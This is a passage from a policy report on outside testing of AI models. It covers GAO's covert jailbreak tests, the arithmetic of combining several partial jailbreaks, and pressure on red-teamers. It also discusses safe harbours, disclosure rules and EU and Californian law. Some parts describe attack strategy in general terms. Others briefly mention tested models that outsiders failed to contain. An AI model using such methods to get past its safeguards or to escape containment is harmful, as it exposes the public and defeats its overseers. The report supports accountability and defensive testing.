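Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI risks, according to Mascaro. The committee could ask the companies for some information that GAO's method couldn't reveal, such as which safeguards were triggered, when, and whether a person looked at the conversations.

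### Why "no universal jailbreak" can still be true

Two months after GAO's tests, Anthropic announced that its bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5's safeguards. The two results could both be right even if they had concerned the same model.

Participants in the Fable bounty tried to get help with hacking, while GAO asked about a homemade bomb and a physical attack on the grid. Developers don't protect every subject equally, as UK AISI's widely varying jailbreak times showed.

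The threshold for success was also different. Anthropic offered a reward for a universal jailbreak, which has to work on nearly everything that its safeguards are meant to block. GAO needed only one plan from each platform, and its investigators could use a different trick for each part of the plan.

An attacker can have a high chance of getting one harmful request answered even if no single jailbreak works on most requests. If every known trick works for 30% of harmful requests, none is close to universal, and the developer can truthfully report that testers found no universal jailbreak. But an attacker with one request and five independent tricks would have a 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, chance that at least one works.

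For assessing the risk from a single patient attacker, GAO's tests are more informative than the developer's statement, because such an attacker does not need a technique that works on everything.

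## How dependence on the developer changes what testers report

Most people who test a model before release depend on its developer for access, and many also depend on it for money and permission to publish. Comparing their reports with GAO's doesn't show how much this dependence matters, because GAO also tested different models, asked for different things and had much poorer access. Better evidence comes from interviews with testers and from an experiment on pollution auditors in India.

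### Interviews with red-teamers

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. They found the participants through professional networks and personal recommendations. Some participants worked for technology companies and others for outside testing firms, universities or government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

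Eleven of them said that red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four described cases where it began just before release. By that stage, a serious finding can delay the launch. One man at an outside testing firm recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

Another outside tester's team broke into the back end of a weather-forecasting system and paused the sensors that fed its AI. Managers at first liked the fake disaster reports the team produced and considered using them on social media. Once they understood how serious the flaw was, they ordered the team to stop. Ren and colleagues attribute the anger to leadership in one passage and to clients in another, so it is unclear whether the pressure came from the tester's employer or the customer.

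Pressure can also shape a test before it starts. Outside firms often negotiate their plans with the developer and the client, whose priorities limit what the testers may attack. Defence teams sometimes review the planned attack categories early and strengthen the system against them.

Suppose the testers of the restaurant chain's cooking assistant submit a plan that includes bedtime-story prompts, and the chain's engineers train the assistant to resist them before the test. The training makes the assistant safer, but the testers will now report few failures. Readers who assume the engineers didn't know the plan will overestimate how well the assistant resists tricks that weren't in it.

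Early review also pushes testers towards new attacks. A manager told one expert on a government project to use his imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. That assumption was risky, since FAR.AI later found dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini by rewriting and recombining attacks that were mostly public.

One university researcher said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws in places the developers have already considered. This is a drawback of the close cooperation that helped the government institutes find flaws in Claude and ChatGPT. Knowing the design probably helps most when testers also have their own ideas for attacking the model.

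The study is small and relies on what participants remembered and chose to tell. Many of them tested shopping, weather or education products rather than frontier models, and the study had no comparison group of testers free from such pressure. It is good evidence that these pressures exist, but not of how common they are at OpenAI's or Google's contractors. Published reports are unlikely to settle that either, because a tester who was lenient with a client is unlikely to admit it.

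### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the factories, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audits were unreliable. An audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors evidently skipped some of them.

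In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 factories that had to submit this kind of audit in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to the new system for 2009 and 2010. The rest stayed under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random. They paid the auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit, while factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average. Engineering colleges, which weren't allowed to compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

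A 20% chance of a repeat measurement is a stronger deterrent than it sounds because the risk of being checked grows with each falsified reading. If the colleges picked readings independently, an auditor who falsified ten would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one checked.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings sat just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Under the new system, the share of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it the most.

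The same audit firms reported more truthfully when the factory no longer chose and paid them. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under one system with its own reports under the other, and the improvement held up, so it did not come simply from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed, though Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat measurements, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat measurements. And if the fee didn't cover the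 cost of the work, auditors would have a reason to skip some of it.

### What carries over to AI

The table compares the two systems with common practice in AI.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Invited testing of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The factory | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | Usually the developer |
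| Who repeats the work | Almost nobody | Independent colleges, for 20% of readings | Rarely anyone |
| Who receives the report | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | The developer, which often approves what the tester publishes |

In one respect, invited AI testers are more dependent than Gujarat's auditors were under the old system, because the auditors' reports went to the regulator. Even when payment doesn't depend on the results, as at OpenAI, a tester may hope for another contract, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that this hope can be a strong reason to please the developer.

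The size of the effect in Gujarat probably doesn't carry over to AI red-teaming. Many of Gujarat's auditors were selling cheap paperwork, whereas firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan sell their skill at breaking systems, and several have helped to publish results that must have been unwelcome to their clients. A more realistic worry is that a dependent tester accepts a narrow scope, stops early, or describes a finding gently, all of which are possible without making a false statement.

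Pollution is also easier to check than a red-team exercise. Competent inspectors should get similar readings from the same chimney a few days apart, whereas two competent red teams may get very different results from the same model, as UK AISI and OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. A second team's success therefore doesn't show that the first was dishonest. An inspector could still check whether a tester's report matches its records, whether it omits successful attacks, and whether the reported attacks still work.

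Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms with standard qualifications. Only a few organisations are able to test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons, and a developer may not trust all of them with an unreleased model. A neutral body could choose at random from a short list of qualified testers, but only if more than one or two testers were on the list.

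Gujarat's regulator could fine a factory or have its electricity cut off. Duflo and colleagues think factories reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. More honest reports about AI models might change developers' behavior much less if nobody with similar powers reads them.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes something that resembles the central pool. It calls on the leading companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start it by bringing its founding members together and providing the first money. This would make testers less dependent on any one company. But the Forum belongs to the companies. If it also chose the testers, they would still have reason to please the industry as a whole, whereas the factories in Gujarat had no say in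 who audited them.

### Testers nobody invited

People can test a model from an ordinary account without a contract, but they still need the developer to let them keep the account. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five banned abuse of the platform, which often included getting past a model's guardrails. The paper concludes that the terms would prohibit independent studies of how easily guardrails break, even though the public needs such studies.

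*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues, 2024) examines how companies enforce their terms of service. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system reproduced other people's work. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

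Researchers also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts getting around technical protections. Both laws have caused trouble for people who study ordinary software. It is less clear how they apply to someone who only types a clever prompt, but a researcher without a legal department may not want to risk a lawsuit. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's investigation of its model amounted to hacking.

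According to Longpre and colleagues, these risks affect which flaws researchers look for and whom they tell. Some study milder subjects than the ones that worry them most, and others share their findings only with close contacts. At the time, much of the research concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which people could run on their own machines without an account, and on OpenAI's models, partly because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. A model could therefore have had fewer published jailbreaks simply because its developer banned people more quickly.

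This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so it can't show how much research others were deterred from doing. FAR.AI and GAO weren't deterred, but FAR.AI is well funded and also works with developers, and GAO is part of the government. A graduate student whose thesis depends on the account used for testing has more to lose than either.

### Safe harbours

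Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises to researchers who test their released models in good faith. The first, a *legal safe harbour*, is that developers would not sue these researchers and would waive any terms that forbid the research. In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, respect privacy, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

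How well a safe harbour protects researchers depends largely on who decides whether they acted in good faith. When the paper came out, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but reserved the "final and sole discretion" to make that decision. Such a promise is least reliable after an embarrassing finding, when a researcher most needs protection. Under the proposal, researchers could instead justify their conduct in court.

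The second promise is a *technical safe harbour*, which protects the researcher's account. A company could let universities or non-profits approve researchers and give them access through the institution's key, making the institution responsible for any misuse. A company that didn't want to share control could instead offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, ideally with an independent reviewer.

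Criminals could abuse these promises by claiming to be researchers. The legal promise is hard to abuse this way because it depends on what people did and doesn't protect anyone who broke the rules. It also covers only lawsuits by the company, not criminal prosecution. The technical promise is riskier because an attacker would like an account that the company has agreed not to suspend. Approval by an outside institution reduces that risk, but Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could pick only a few friendly institutions, which would bring back the dependence they want to remove.

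A protected account also can't show how well a company catches attackers, so technical safe harbours wouldn't replace covert tests like GAO's.

### Reporting a flaw that affects several companies

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI model may not know whom to tell. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, compared his work on AI with his earlier job testing software, a field with established rules about whom to notify and when. A flaw in an AI model may also affect every company that builds products on the model, and there was no settled way to reach them all.

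Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a possible answer, coordinated flaw disclosure. It adapts the system that security researchers use for software, in which the finder and the affected companies agree on when to publish. Developers would publish fuller descriptions of what their models are meant to do, so that finders could tell whether a behaviour counts as a flaw. Automated checks would help confirm reports, and an adjudication process would settle disputes. The system would cover more kinds of flaws as people found new uses for the models.

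The Fable 5 dispute shows why adjudication matters, because no neutral body existed to decide between Anthropic's view of the bypass and the government's. Shared reporting would also help, because attacks that work on one model often work on others, and a researcher who tells only one developer may leave the rest exposed.

Some people at the workshop thought that AI needed few new procedures for handling flaws. Casey Ellis, who founded the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, thought finding AI flaws was very similar to finding software flaws. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University's AI security response team said that ordinary secure programming would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. The existing process for software flaws should work for those. It works less well when the flaw is a harmful answer, because people may disagree about whether anything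 needs fixing, and a single patch may not fix it.

### What developers have adopted

After seeing an early draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope somewhat ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

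The broadest survey, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. Among companies that build models, just 8% lacked a reporting channel. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% had some kind of safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others.

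The main gap in the policies was jailbreaks. Eleven mentioned them, but only three accepted them as valid reports. Google's explanation was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. The first reason makes sense for ordinary security flaws, where the usual victim is another user, but makes little sense when the danger is that the user builds a weapon. A policy's safe-harbour clause may also be of little help to testers whose findings the policy excludes.

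In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research that companies can adopt. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the safe harbour builds on earlier protections, including the Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A standard text spares researchers from interpreting each company's wording, but it protects them only at companies that adopt it.

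Two months later, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't qualify as security flaws. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that the bounty excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm. OpenAI handles some of the most dangerous jailbreaks in private programmes. Its *Bio Bug Bounty*, for example, selects testers from applicants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

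There are good reasons to be careful with jailbreaks for biological weapons, but under this arrangement researchers can get permission and a reward for this work only if they become invited testers and accept limits on publication. Anyone who wants to publish freely has to work without the protection that permission gives.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and a company can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model for these risks unless it is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process,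 or the company searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified.

The second exception could matter a great deal because few testers are qualified. The Code limits the damage by requiring the company to treat the missing evaluation as an added source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Even so, a company that sets demanding qualifications or a tight schedule could end up with no suitable applicants.

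The Code also contains a limited safe harbour. After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to their models and may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. A company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. These terms are much better for the tester than the OpenAI contract that lets the company withhold approval without giving a reason. But the safe harbour applies to evaluators the company has accepted under its own criteria, so it does little for an outside tester with an ordinary account.

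The Code also requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). The company can choose whether employees or outsiders do the assessment.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and report how much outsiders took part in their assessments. A company that involved no outsiders can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

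A Californian developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to promise little, since a statement that they "may consider" outside tests is hard to break, unlike a commitment to an outside test of every model. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the median score was 18%. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

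### The case for testing in-house

Developers have serious reasons to do most of the testing themselves, and secrecy is probably the most important. An outside tester may need an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or a description of how the classifiers work, and every person given access to these could leak them. The tests at Irregular and UK AISI also showed that outsiders can fail to contain the models they receive.

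Speed is another reason to have employees test models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, and they expect assurance about a model's behaviour to go out of date quickly as people invent new jailbreaks. Employees can attack each version on the day it is ready, whereas an outside team first needs a contract, access and time to learn how the system works.

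The third reason is that few people have the skills to red-team these models, and many of them already work for the developers. Someone who understands both virology and language models can do more good by testing every version of a model than by coming in to test once before release. If regulators required several outside teams for each launch, some would probably be weak, and a clean report from a weak team could be worse than no report if customers trusted it.

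These are strong arguments for having good internal testers, but weaker ones for keeping outsiders away. The argument about secrecy is often stretched too far. It supports limits on who handles dangerous material and what they publish, but it doesn't require the developer to control the conclusions. GAO published its findings without its prompts, and FAR.AI removed sensitive details from its report. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute similarly recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods as openly as possible but withhold details such as weapons data or working jailbreaks. The need to keep a technique secret is also no reason to hide an accident, and Google's silence over the Irregular incidents protected no technique that an attacker could have used.

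To reduce the risk of leaks, Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access based on what they need, having them work in a secure room that the company controls, and limiting how long their access lasts. These measures would work better for an inspector who reads records than for a red team that needs to run thousands of attacks with its own tools.

The argument about speed depends partly on the developer's choice. OpenAI could have sent UK AISI a working copy of GPT-5.5's final safeguards and waited for the result. A delay does harm a developer when competitors are about to release their own models, but the developer decides that this harm outweighs the value of the check. Outside tests also needn't start from nothing each time, since many developers, as Gomez and colleagues note, already fit third-party evaluations into their release process.

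The shortage of expert testers is the hardest problem to solve quickly. More money for outside testers would help, as would longer contracts that let them train people. In the meantime, it makes sense to have independent teams check the claims for which a developer's own word is least convincing, such as a claim that its safeguards are strong enough for a dangerous model to go on sale. The developer's own employees can do most of the routine testing.

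Internal testers also need some protection from the people who want to launch the product. A red-teamer who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and makeup told Ren and colleagues about a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Gomez and colleagues recommend an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, as is normal at banks and listed companies, possibly with help from outside specialists. That would make it harder for a product manager to hide a bad result, though the board could still keep it from the public.
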